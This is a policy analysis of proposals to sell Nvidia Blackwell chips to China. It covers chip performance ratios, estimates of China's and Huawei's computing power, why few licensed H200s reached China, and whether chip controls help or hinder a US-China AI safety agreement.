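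Developers do most training at 16-bit and 8-bit precision, so those ratios are the best guide to training speed. Blackwell is about 2.3 to 2.5 times as fast as the H200 by those measures. The advantage can be smaller in practice because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated in December 2025 that Blackwell was about 1.5 times as fast as the H200 for training and five times as fast for running models, according to *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell*.

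The ratio for running a model varies more because it depends on how many people are using the chip at once. When a chip serves one user, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. If the weights take up 80 gigabytes, an H20 can read through them at most 50 times a second, an H200 60 times and a B200 100 times, so Blackwell is at most twice as fast. Storing the weights in 4 bits rather than 8 would shorten the fetch on the H200 as well as on Blackwell, although the H200 must convert them to a longer format before multiplying. When a chip serves many users together, it can use each fetched weight for all of them, so arithmetic speed matters more and Blackwell's advantage grows.

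Companies benefit from 4-bit arithmetic only if their models still work well with numbers that coarse. Nvidia reports that its 4-bit format is often within about 1% of 8-bit accuracy. If so, the 7.6-fold advantage in the table is real for a company serving a finished model to many customers, but much less useful to a company training a new model the usual way.

The gap widens again when whole racks are compared. According to Nvidia's *Blackwell Datasheet* (2026), the 72 chips in its GB200 NVL72 rack can exchange 130 terabytes of data a second. The eight Hopper chips in a typical server can exchange about 7 terabytes a second. Nvidia (2025) advertises that such racks train a very large language model four times as fast as systems built on the H100, which has the same arithmetic speed as the H200. That is well above the chip-to-chip ratio, and Nvidia attributes part of the gain to the faster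 links. Nvidia also reports a tenfold improvement over H200 servers in running some models. Both performance claims come from the seller and are based on work that suits the new racks.

### Where the figure of eight may come from

The closest published match to the eightfold figure is in a technical article about the B300's design, where Nvidia says the chip's dense 4-bit speed is 7.5 times that of the H100 and H200. Those older chips have no 4-bit speed, so the comparison has to use their 8-bit speed. The result rounds up to eight, and "up to" would be a fair description of it. No public document connects the letter to that article.

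The eightfold figure may also come from a comparison with the A800, which fits the phrase "older processors sold to China" quite well. Guru3D's *NVIDIA Introduces New Product Line for China Adhering to US Export Regulations* gives its link speed as 400 gigabytes per second, against 600 for the A100 it was based on, but the two chips had the same arithmetic speed. AnandTech puts the A100 at 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second. At the same precision, the B200 is 7.2 times as fast and the B300 8.0 times. This is the most straightforward way to get the signers' eightfold ratio, but China had since been able to replace the A800 with licensed H200s.

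The signers may also have taken the number from press coverage, which often gives such figures without the conditions attached. Engadget's *NVIDIA is reportedly developing an AI chip for China* describes Blackwell as "between seven and 30 times faster" than Nvidia's previous platform, a range too wide to be much use for comparing two chips.

The signers' eightfold figure is defensible as a best case, but it poorly summarizes what China would gain. A reader in September 2026 would probably have taken "older processors" to mean the H200s Nvidia was then shipping. Blackwell's advantage over those chips was closer to twofold for training new models, the work most closely tied to an AI race.

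### Using more of the weaker chips

A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, so a faster chip does not by itself make a country's AI industry faster by the same factor. A company would need about 2,270 H200s or 15,200 H20s to match the combined TPP of 1,000 B200s.

Running the larger number of chips uses more electricity. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, while a B200 draws 1,000 according to AnandTech and a maximum of 1,200 according to Lockwood. The 2,270 H200s would therefore need about 1.6 megawatts, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 for the B200s, not counting cooling. The difference is much larger for 4-bit work, where a company would need more than seven H200s, drawing over 5,000 watts, to match one B300 drawing 1,400.

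More chips also need more cables and switches, and they spend more time exchanging results. Huawei has accepted these drawbacks in its CloudMatrix 384, which links hundreds of its own weaker chips. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) acknowledged that the machine outperforms Nvidia's 72-chip rack on one benchmark, but with more than five times as many chips. The committee thought total computing power mattered more than the performance of any one server. It also quoted SemiAnalysis's view that China has "no power constraints, just silicon constraints". If that is right, the extra electricity is a minor problem for Chinese companies and the number of chips is the main one.

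A lower price can also make up for much of a slower chip's disadvantage. *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025), published by the Institute for Progress, argued that the B30A would give China roughly the same capabilities as the B300 because it was expected to offer half the performance at half the price. A company with a fixed budget could buy twice as many B30As and get about the same computing power.

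BIS took a similar approach to quantity in November 2026, when it began to require licences for chips going to data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined TPP of 12,000,000. A data centre would reach it with about 760 H200s, 333 B200s or 200 B300s.

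A company can make up for a weaker chip by buying more of them, but the H200 licences limited each buyer to 75,000, which have about as much TPP as 33,000 B200s. If Trump let a company buy 75,000 B200s instead, its computing power from licensed chips would rise by a factor of 2.3.

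## Would selling China better chips speed up its AI?

Selling China better chips would probably speed up its AI, provided the chips arrived in large numbers. Chinese companies own about 5% of the world's AI computing power, and Huawei is unlikely to make enough chips to close the gap before 2030. If the US let ten Chinese companies buy 75,000 Blackwell chips each, China's computing power could grow by more than half. But Beijing has let in only a small share of the H200 chips that Washington approved, and Chinese developers have come close to matching the best American models with the chips they have.

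### China's share of computing power

The signers assume Chinese developers are short of computing power. In a January letter to Lutnick, released by the Office of Rep. Amo, House members quoted the view that a lack of advanced chips is "the one thing holding China back in AI".

Leading American developers have been buying computing power as if it limits them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that OpenAI quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, reaching the equivalent of 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training, and the rest to serve around a billion users.

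Researchers compare chips in H100-equivalents, which they calculate by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. An H200 counts as one, an H20 as 0.15 and a B200 as 2.3. The measure doesn't include memory, so it is a better guide to how well a chip trains models than to how well it runs them.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two similar estimates of China's total computing power. Aqib Zakaria added up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and Chinese use of Western cloud services, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague who had not seen that number estimated how much computing China's AI work needs and got 2.8 million. The colleague admits to a lot of guesswork and says both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

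Companies cannot run work they have no chips for, so an estimate based on today's workloads will tend to be close to today's supply even if China wants more chips.

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in the leading AI chips sold in recent years. That was less than any one of the biggest American cloud companies owned, and the Chinese share had fallen over time. Epoch AI puts the combined share of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at 71%. The Chinese share covers Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips bought by customers in mainland China, so it leaves out chips from smaller Chinese chipmakers and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

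The largest uncertainty is how many chips have been smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median would be about a third of China's total, which implies a total of around 2 million. Even the higher ChinaTalk estimates give all of China's companies together less than twice the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

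### What Huawei can make

China also makes its own AI chips, but going by Epoch AI's estimates, Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. The newest, the Ascend 950, has about half the 8-bit speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's output for the year would be about 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million. With Huawei at the top of Epoch's confidence interval and Nvidia at the bottom, Huawei would still produce only 6% as much computing power.

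Epoch worked out the number of chips from the memory that Huawei could get. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor, and Chinese factories have only begun to make it in quantity. Epoch's median estimate for 2026 has four parts:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs, which use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply
- 430,000 older Ascend 910Cs, with foreign HBM that Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled in by the end of 2025
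- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM
- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Chinese companies bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before US restrictions took effect in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to use up that supply this year. If Huawei then had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. In Epoch's very optimistic case for 2030, China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers a month as at the end of 2026, but Huawei still makes only 12% to 18% of the computing power that Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2028.

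Other estimates of Huawei's output are similar or lower. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026. An earlier Bloomberg report, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, described a plan for up to 1.6 million dies, the pieces of silicon inside a chip. The 910C and the 950 each use two processor dies, so that is enough for about 800,000 chips. Huawei's past output also relied heavily on foreign factories. According to The Decoder, SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips.

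Tom's Hardware gives a more favorable comparison for Huawei, placing its 950PR between Nvidia's H100 and H200. That ranking makes sense if it compares the 950PR's 4-bit speed (2,000 trillion operations a second) with the Nvidia chips' 8-bit speed (1,979 trillion). At the same precision, the H200 is twice as fast as the 950PR.

Huawei plans to double its chips' performance in each of the next two generations. If it succeeds, its chips will match the H200's arithmetic speed in late 2027 and come close to the B200's in late 2028. A Chinese company that buys an H200 in 2026 therefore gets performance it could not buy at home for another year or more, and for a Blackwell chip the wait would be about two years. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that a country needs good chips in very large numbers to build leading models, and by these estimates Huawei will have neither the quality nor the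 quantity for several years.

### Whether American buyers lose out

The signers want to keep the best chips for domestic use, and the argument for doing so was strong in late 2025, when chips were scarce. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November investor call, executives said cloud companies had sold out of capacity and named memory and factory space among the constraints.

Two months later, just after BIS published its H200 rule, Moolenaar raised the memory shortage in a letter to Lutnick. He called it an "immediate challenge" under the rule's condition on US supply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Memory Shortage to Hit Nvidia China Approvals, US Lawmaker Says* (2026). The shortage continued, and Epoch AI notes that Nvidia is cutting the memory of its flagship chip for next year because memory has become scarce and expensive.

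A B300 carries about twice as much memory as an H200, so the memory in 750,000 H200s would be enough for roughly 370,000 B300s, if Nvidia could use it in either chip. In that case, selling China that many H200s would reduce the supply of chips for American buyers, even though few of them still want H200s. Selling China Blackwells would compete directly with American orders.

### Military use

Pottinger's January warning about China's military covered nuclear weapons, cyber warfare, drones and biological warfare, among other things. Mast made a similar argument for a chip-tracking bill, saying advanced chips "drive everything taking place on the battlefields" in Iran, Russia and Ukraine, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Both described what such chips can do, but neither pointed to a Chinese weapon or unit that uses H200s. Nvidia says the Chinese military has not bought its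 chips.

The clearest evidence of a military connection is that some of the approved buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD all had US approval to buy AI chips and are all on the list, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The Pentagon added some buyers only after their licences were approved. Being listed doesn't prove that a company would let the army use its chips, since these are also some of China's biggest consumer businesses. But the US depends largely on the same companies to report how they use the chips.

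Military use is a weaker reason than commercial use for limiting the number of chips. A military that wants to analyse satellite images or steer drones might need a few thousand chips. China already has the equivalent of more than 2 million H100s, so refusing to sell it Blackwells would not stop it from setting some chips aside for the military. A ban would matter more if the military wanted the most capable general-purpose models, because it would then depend on the same developers and scarce chips as everyone else in China.

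### How much 750,000 Blackwells would add

Suppose the US let ten Chinese companies buy 75,000 B200s each, the most that a single H200 licence seems to have allowed. The calculation assumes that:

- China starts with 2.7 million H100-equivalents, the lower of the two ChinaTalk estimates;
- every chip arrives and goes into use;
- a B200 counts as 2.27 H100-equivalents, because its 8-bit speed is 4,500 trillion operations a second and the H100's is 1,979 trillion;
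- the sale does not displace any chips that the companies would have bought, rented or smuggled anyway.

The shipment would then add 750,000 × 2.27, or about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. That is a 63% increase in China's stock, about as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 and nearly twice what Huawei will make in 2026. Other shipments would give quite different results:

| Shipment | H100-equivalents added | Increase in China's stock |
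|---|---|---|
| 750,000 H200s | 0.75 million | 28% |
| 750,000 B200s | 1.7 million | 63% |
| 750,000 B300s, by 8-bit speed | 1.9 million | 70% |
| 750,000 B300s, by TPP (counts their 4-bit speed) | 2.8 million | 105% |
| 75,000 B200s (a tenth arrive) | 0.17 million | 6% |

The percentage increase also depends on the size of China's starting stock. If the stock is 2 million, as Epoch's figures imply, the 750,000 B200s would add 85%. If it is 2.7 million plus all of Huawei's 2026 output, the B200s would add 48%.

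Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025. At that pace, it takes a little over five months to grow by 63%, so the B200s would put China's stock about five months ahead of where it would otherwise be. China's falling share of the world's stock suggests that its own stock is growing more slowly, in which case the gain would be longer. China's AI models may not advance by the same amount of time, because developers also improve their models by finding better methods.

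The last assumption probably makes the increase too large. A company that can buy Blackwells legally has less reason to smuggle them or rent them abroad. For a company already using rented Blackwells, a legal sale might mostly change where the chips are and who controls them.

### The case for selling

Nvidia and Sacks argued that the US gains more from China's dependence on American chips than from China's shortage of them. Developers who use Nvidia chips write their software for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and find it hard to switch. If they stay with Nvidia, Huawei loses customers and income that would help it catch up. The administration also said that little was at risk because the chips on sale were generations behind the latest ones, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026).

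Epoch AI gives some support to the point about software. Much of Nvidia's lead comes from working with developers who push its chips to their limits and expose problems, which Nvidia then fixes. CANN, Huawei's equivalent of Nvidia's CUDA software, is years behind. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Export controls push more Chinese developers onto Ascend chips, which gives Huawei the practice and feedback it has been missing. Huawei would lose some of that if those developers could buy Nvidia's H200s.

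The argument about Huawei's income is weaker. Huawei expects about $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, up 60% from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market*. But Huawei may only have kept pace with China's whole market for high-end AI chips, which TrendForce had projected would grow more than 60%, so the increase may not be the result Sacks feared from a ban. Memory supply also limits Huawei's production more than demand does. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, it loses little income when a Chinese company also buys H200s.

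Investment in Chinese memory doesn't seem to depend on Nvidia's sales either. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT, the largest Chinese memory maker, to start 100,000 wafers a month for HBM in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Beijing wants China to be self-sufficient in chips, and Washington's reversals on the H20 gave Chinese firms a reason to distrust American supply. The evidence on investment mostly supports Pottinger's reply that Sacks's argument was a "fantasy", though Pottinger was too dismissive if he also meant the software.

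White House officials had another reason to think a ban achieved little. They had concluded that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 performed as well as Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell rack, according to a press report that the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party questioned in December 2025. Even if the machines match, Huawei cannot build nearly as many. All 1.5 million of its 2026 chips would fill about 3,900 of its machines, while Nvidia's 5.9 million would fill about 82,000 racks. Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026) reported that witnesses at the January hearing doubted China was about to overtake the US but warned that more American chips would help China.

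Nvidia also has a large commercial interest in the question. Huang put the Chinese market at about $50 billion a year. But the company can pay for its research without sales to China. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, it spent $7.1 billion on research and development and returned about $26 billion to shareholders (Nvidia 2026).

### Why so few H200s reached China

The H200 licences should have tested these arguments, but Nvidia sold few of the chips in China. H200 sales there made up less than 1% of its $89.0 billion data centre revenue that quarter, or less than $890 million. At about $35,000 a chip, that is at most about 25,000 chips.

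In November, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published records showing that BIS had approved sales of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Sellers had asked to export 3.4 million. The tables are dated May 11 and mark the sales "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so they are compatible with very low sales that summer.

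The records also show that the licences allowed no more than about 655,000 Nvidia chips, because at least 225,000 of the approved chips were AMD's. In May, the licences had appeared to allow about 750,000 H200s. Tencent and ByteDance could each buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia, and a subsidiary of each could buy another 75,000 from AMD, so 75,000 was not a firm limit for each company.

The 3.4 million figure is hard to interpret as a measure of demand. It exceeds China's entire estimated chip stock in H100-equivalents, and at H200 prices that many chips would cost about $119 billion, more than twice Huang's estimate of the yearly market. Several sellers may have applied to supply the same customers, which would inflate the total. Even so, the figure does not fit well with Nvidia's statement that the licences had attracted little interest.

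Beijing's restrictions explain most of the difference between approvals and sales. Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had each received only about 10,000, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). James reported in August that Beijing's import permits required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

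The estimate of 600,000 chips may be too high. At $35,000 each, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in the third quarter would be about 70,000 chips. Adding the second quarter brings the total to fewer than 100,000. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the sales, or the chips in Hong Kong came partly from elsewhere, or Reuters' sources overestimated the number.

American conditions probably played a smaller part. Forkast argues that the January rule's requirements made it commercially unviable for Nvidia to sell its best hardware in China. But BIS approved hundreds of thousands of chips under those requirements, and Nvidia's sales rose once Beijing began to let some in, though the company had forecast no such revenue for the quarter. The two governments' policies are not entirely separate causes, because the American routing requirement added to Beijing's fear of tampering.

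Price does not explain much either, even with the 25% charge. Epoch assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs about $20,000, or $40,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with $35,000 for the H200. Huawei's chip is better value for work that depends on memory speed, at about $5 per gigabyte per second against $7 for the H200. Some companies that mainly run models might therefore choose Huawei without any pressure from Beijing. Few would do so if they could buy a B300, which at Epoch's price of about $40,000 costs $16,000 per H100-equivalent and matches the Ascend on memory speed per dollar.

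Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China by mid-November and has not explained why. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive after Huang resigned that month, did not say whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg reported that Harvey Jones, the new chair, said "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". His comment suggests that politics played some part in the halt.

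Sacks's theory has therefore not had a proper test, because Chinese developers could not become more dependent on H200s that never reached them. The episode does show that the plan needed Beijing's cooperation, which Beijing had strong reasons to refuse. Epoch AI finds that Chinese companies still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it, but their government would rather they did not. Beijing might refuse Blackwells too, or it might accept them because Huawei will have nothing comparable before late 2028.

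### What DeepSeek and other Chinese models show

Chinese models are much closer in performance to American ones than the difference in computing power would suggest. The website *US vs China*, citing Stanford University's AI Index for 2026, puts the gap between the two countries' best models at 2.7 percentage points, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. Almost all of the narrowing happened under American export controls, while China's share of the world's computing power was falling.

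This is the hardest evidence for the signers to explain. If chips were the only thing holding China back, the gap should have grown. But the score may overstate how good Chinese models are. It draws partly on the Arena leaderboard, where users compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Two models can do equally well on everyday questions but differ widely on long or difficult tasks. The comparison also leaves out models that American companies have built but not released.

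DeepSeek is the usual example of how much good engineering can make up for a Chinese company's limited chips. It reported using 2,048 H800s to train V3, which it released in December 2024. Its engineers wrote software to work around the slow links between the H800s. V3 competed with American models that had probably taken far more computing power to train.

DeepSeek's V3 did not show that weak hardware is enough. The company trained it on H800s, which matched the H100's arithmetic speed and were more than six times as fast as the H20 that Nvidia later designed for China. DeepSeek's count of chips also covered only V3's final training, not the earlier experiments. When the company tried to train R2 on Huawei's inferior chips, it could not finish. American developers can copy DeepSeek's published methods and use them on many more chips.

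Catching up also costs less than leading. A developer can train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, and avoid some of the expense of discovering how to produce them. In an April statement after a classified briefing, Crawford and Mast, the Republican chairmen of the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs committees, accused China of using distillation, smuggling and remote access to get ahead (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). They also said export controls had "strengthened America's advantage", but they released no figures, so the public cannot check how they reached that conclusion.

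More Blackwell chips might do less for Chinese companies' leaderboard rankings than for the rest of their AI work. A company with few chips can put most of them into one good model, but that leaves fewer for experiments and customers. With more chips, it could serve more people, run AI agents for longer on each task, and try several ideas at once instead of having to pick one.

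## Can the United States withhold chips from China and still reach an AI safety agreement with it?

Washington and Beijing reached one small agreement on AI while the US was withholding its best chips. At a meeting in Peru in November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to launch nuclear weapons, according to Brookings (2025). Khanna wants a much more ambitious agreement, a binding treaty that would slow the development of the most advanced AI and include inspections. Chip controls probably make such a treaty harder to negotiate, because Beijing would see a slowdown as a way to keep China behind. But the controls would also limit what China could gain by breaking the treaty.

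### Khanna's hearing and letters

Khanna held an online hearing on September 23, the day Tokuda's press release appeared and the day before Trump met Xi. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP announced that the hearing's subject was an agreement to pace AI development and guard against loss of control (people becoming unable to correct or stop an AI system) and misalignment (a system pursuing aims its developers did not intend). Khanna, the committee's senior Democrat, had to convene the hearing himself because committee chairmen call official ones.

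The scheduled witnesses included Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, and Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre. Before the hearing, IANS reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had not committed to testify, despite Khanna's repeated requests. IANS's *US lawmaker warns of catastrophic AI risks* (2026), published a week after the hearing, describes what Khanna did next but not what the witnesses said.

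Before the hearing, Khanna had written to Moonshot AI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, three of China's leading AI developers. He asked them to join American laboratories in slowing the development of more advanced systems until safeguards caught up. None replied by his September 22 deadline. Their silence is weak evidence about whether chip restrictions stand in the way of an agreement, because a Chinese company could hardly promise to admit foreign inspectors without Beijing's approval, and a letter from an opposition congressman gave it little reason to try.

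Khanna wrote to the companies again after the hearing. According to IANS, he asked:

- whether they are building AI that can repeatedly improve itself, and what would stop people from losing control of it;
- when they plan to develop artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or far exceeds human abilities;
- whether they have "kill switches" that could disable such a system;
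- how they test models before release, including for dangerous biological capabilities;
- whether they would accept independent inspections and join US-China working groups on ways to verify an agreement.

In the letters, Khanna accused the companies of involvement in censorship and human rights abuses, of supporting China's military, and of illicitly distilling American models. He argued that each refusal strengthened the case for a treaty between the two governments. IANS does not report that he offered anything in return.

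In the same week, Khanna asked Trump to keep the best chips away from companies like Alibaba and DeepSeek and asked the companies to slow down. To them, the two requests may have looked like a single campaign, since Alibaba already had US approval to buy H200s and DeepSeek had struggled to train a model without Nvidia chips. Khanna did not treat the requests as contradictory. In a speech in New York on September 21, he presented safeguards against losing control of AI, economic competitiveness and deterrence as parts of a single China policy. In December, he told another unofficial hearing on US-China AI and cyber risks that Congress should regulate and tax AI, according to IANS's *Ro Khanna says US Congress must regulate, tax AI to protect jobs* (2026).

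### The other appeals for talks

On September 18, Gregory Meeks, Ami Bera and Sara Jacobs led 26 other Democrats in asking Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent for something more modest, a sustained dialogue with China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats list four aims: shared safety standards and red lines; a permanent crisis channel, also used to report unusual events; limits on the spread of advanced AI to third parties; and contact between American and Chinese researchers. None of these would require either country to slow down, and a crisis channel would not need inspectors.

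Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat who also signed that letter, wanted more countries involved. *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 14 that House Democrats were circulating a letter in which Ansari urged Trump to lead an international effort on a global framework.

Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues came closer to Khanna's position. In a September 23 letter, they asked Trump to negotiate a formal agreement with Xi on the development, testing and use of the most capable models. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*, the senators wanted human control over autonomous systems and "technological verification" that each side was keeping its word.

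Some Republicans also supported talks. On September 24, the Problem Solvers Caucus (2026), a bipartisan House group, called for more US-China coordination on testing and incident reporting. It also wanted clear consequences for AI-enabled attacks on American infrastructure. It argued that the US could set rules for AI and strengthen its technological lead at the same time.

At least two of the chip letter's 15 signers, Tokuda and Khanna, also wanted AI talks with China. They were among the Select Committee's eleven Democrats, all of whom urged Trump on September 23 to make AI a central topic of his meeting with Xi. Neither signed the letter led by Meeks, Bera and Jacobs, which also asked for talks, and the Cantwell letter came from senators. Maui Now does not name the chip letter's other 13 signers, so the overlap may be larger.

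Several critics of chip sales who are not among the known signers of Tokuda's letter took the same position. Gabe Amo, whose office had released the January letter challenging the H200 decision, signed the September 18 letter. Meeks had complained in July that the administration had stopped blacklisting Chinese companies. Schumer told the Senate that limits on technology transfers were compatible with safeguards against AI risks, but he meant domestic safeguards, which don't need China's consent.

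### How China describes the controls and the risks

The Chinese government presents US export controls as an attempt to hold back China's development. Earlier in 2026, it said the chip bills in Congress and similar measures would "severely undermine the international economic and trade order", Roll Call reported.

Chinese state media were just as suspicious of American calls for a slowdown. On September 12 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Three days later, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *China Fires Back at AI Slowdown Proposal Ahead of Trump-Xi Meeting* that China had rejected such calls. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, then published two articles attacking the calls. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, cited Chinese experts who thought Americans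 on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) attributed the proposal to a wish for market dominance.

But Chinese leaders also describe AI as dangerous. At the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China set up, Xi said that people must take AI's risks seriously and ensure it is "always under human control". *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, notes that he also expressed some openness to international cooperation on governing AI. Some experts took the speech as a sign that Beijing might restrict Chinese open models, which anyone can download, if they caused security problems.

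A speech by Xi is a better guide than the Global Times to what the party wants officials to think. Neither shows whether Beijing would let foreigners inspect its data centres, and American officials may not know either. Khanna asked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, for a formal assessment of how well Xi and the party understand catastrophic AI risks.

China's state broadcaster, CCTV, gave the clearest indication of Beijing's terms in a post around the start of September. According to the Center for American Progress, China wanted the US to separate a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition", and to prove that any rules would also bind American companies. Neither condition is explicitly about chips, though the first may be a complaint about the chip restrictions.

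The think tank considers the second condition mostly met because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits of advanced models. That seems generous, since the audits do not begin until January 2028 and China may want a commitment from the federal government rather than from Illinois.

### Does a lead in chips give Washington leverage?

Amodei supports both things Khanna wants. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes him as vocal about restricting chips, and he met Elizabeth Warren in February just before she announced a bill to ban some sales. The usual argument for combining the two is that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down without falling behind. Tarun Chhabra (2025), then Anthropic's head of national security policy, supplied the main premise when he told a Senate committee that China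 was investing heavily in energy, talent and computing power, and "meaningfully lags only on compute". If so, chips are the most valuable thing Washington can still withhold from China.

A lead could give Washington time or leverage, but each requires a different policy. Chips give Washington leverage in negotiations only if it would supply them in return for sufficient concessions. Tokuda and Khanna asked Trump to make no concessions at all. Under their policy, he could threaten tighter controls, such as an end to H200 licences, but could not offer looser ones. Threatening to stop H200 sales would put little pressure on Beijing, which was already keeping most of those chips out.

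The argument that withholding chips gains time is stronger, but the gain is modest. A shipment of 750,000 B200s would put China's stock of computing power roughly five months ahead of where it would otherwise be, so refusing the sale would delay China by at most about five months. The delay also helps safety only if American companies use it to make their systems safer, and the administration and its allies in Congress showed little interest in that. House Speaker Mike Johnson and Bessent both treated moving fast as the way to protect the US lead. Johnson said in September that a moratorium would make the US lose its edge over China, and Bessent said "We can't pause" because the Chinese would not.

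Chip limits would be more useful after an agreement than before one, because they would make cheating harder. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so a country short of them can do less in secret. Smuggling would weaken this protection. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China through 2025 had almost 40% as much computing power as OpenAI had at the end of that year. A developer that gathered even part of that supply in hidden data centres could train a powerful model.

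### Do the controls make China less willing?

Controls also make an agreement harder for Beijing to accept. If both countries stopped building more powerful models, the US would be ahead. The bigger the US advantage in chips, the more a slowdown resembles a promise by China to stay second. Qi's experts made a version of this argument and warned that a zero-sum approach could split the global AI supply chain.

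Bernie Sanders is the best-known American politician to challenge the idea of an AI race with China. In April he brought together researchers from both countries to discuss the "existential threat" of AI, according to Axios' *Sanders splits with Washington on AI arms race with China* (2026). Industry groups also argue that new chip legislation would damage diplomacy. In a September letter, the Information Technology Industry Council and others objected that a bill to track chips would reinforce the perception that American products "cannot be trusted". The council's members include Nvidia and AMD, which want to sell chips. The complaint is mostly about customers' trust rather than safety talks.

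Trump eased the controls in July 2025 and again that December, but Beijing still rejected the slowdown proposal in September 2026. This suggests that the controls weren't the main obstacle to an agreement, but the evidence is weak because Blackwell chips remained off limits and Trump doesn't seem to have asked for anything on AI safety in return. His published terms for the H200 covered payment, supply to American customers, security and military use.

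The 2024 nuclear statement is the main evidence that controls do not prevent agreement. Two rounds of US chip restrictions were in force when Biden and Xi endorsed it, and Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory the following month. Trump and Xi also announced an AI dialogue at their September 2026 summit, with the ban on Blackwell still in place. But the nuclear statement required little of either side. It involved no inspections, and neither government had announced any plan to let AI launch its missiles. A treaty to slow AI would require both governments to give up something they badly want, and they have never tried to negotiate one.

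### Keeping chips out of the safety talks

The Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments discuss safety without first settling their dispute over chips. It argued that this requires self-interest rather than trust. A rogue AI that caused nationwide chaos could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and Beijing probably worries most about an American company rushing out an unsafe model. The think tank therefore wanted negotiators not to spend all their time on export controls and distillation. It suggested an emergency line for AI incidents, an agreed definition of a genuine security threat, a regular working group, open publication of research on controlling AI, and a joint statement by the two presidents.

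The nuclear principle came out of a similar approach. Brookings and a Chinese partner institution ran unofficial talks between experts from both countries. The experts found early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, so they wrote a glossary and published it in August 2024. They also found common ground on nuclear launch decisions, and Biden and Xi endorsed the principle in November 2024.

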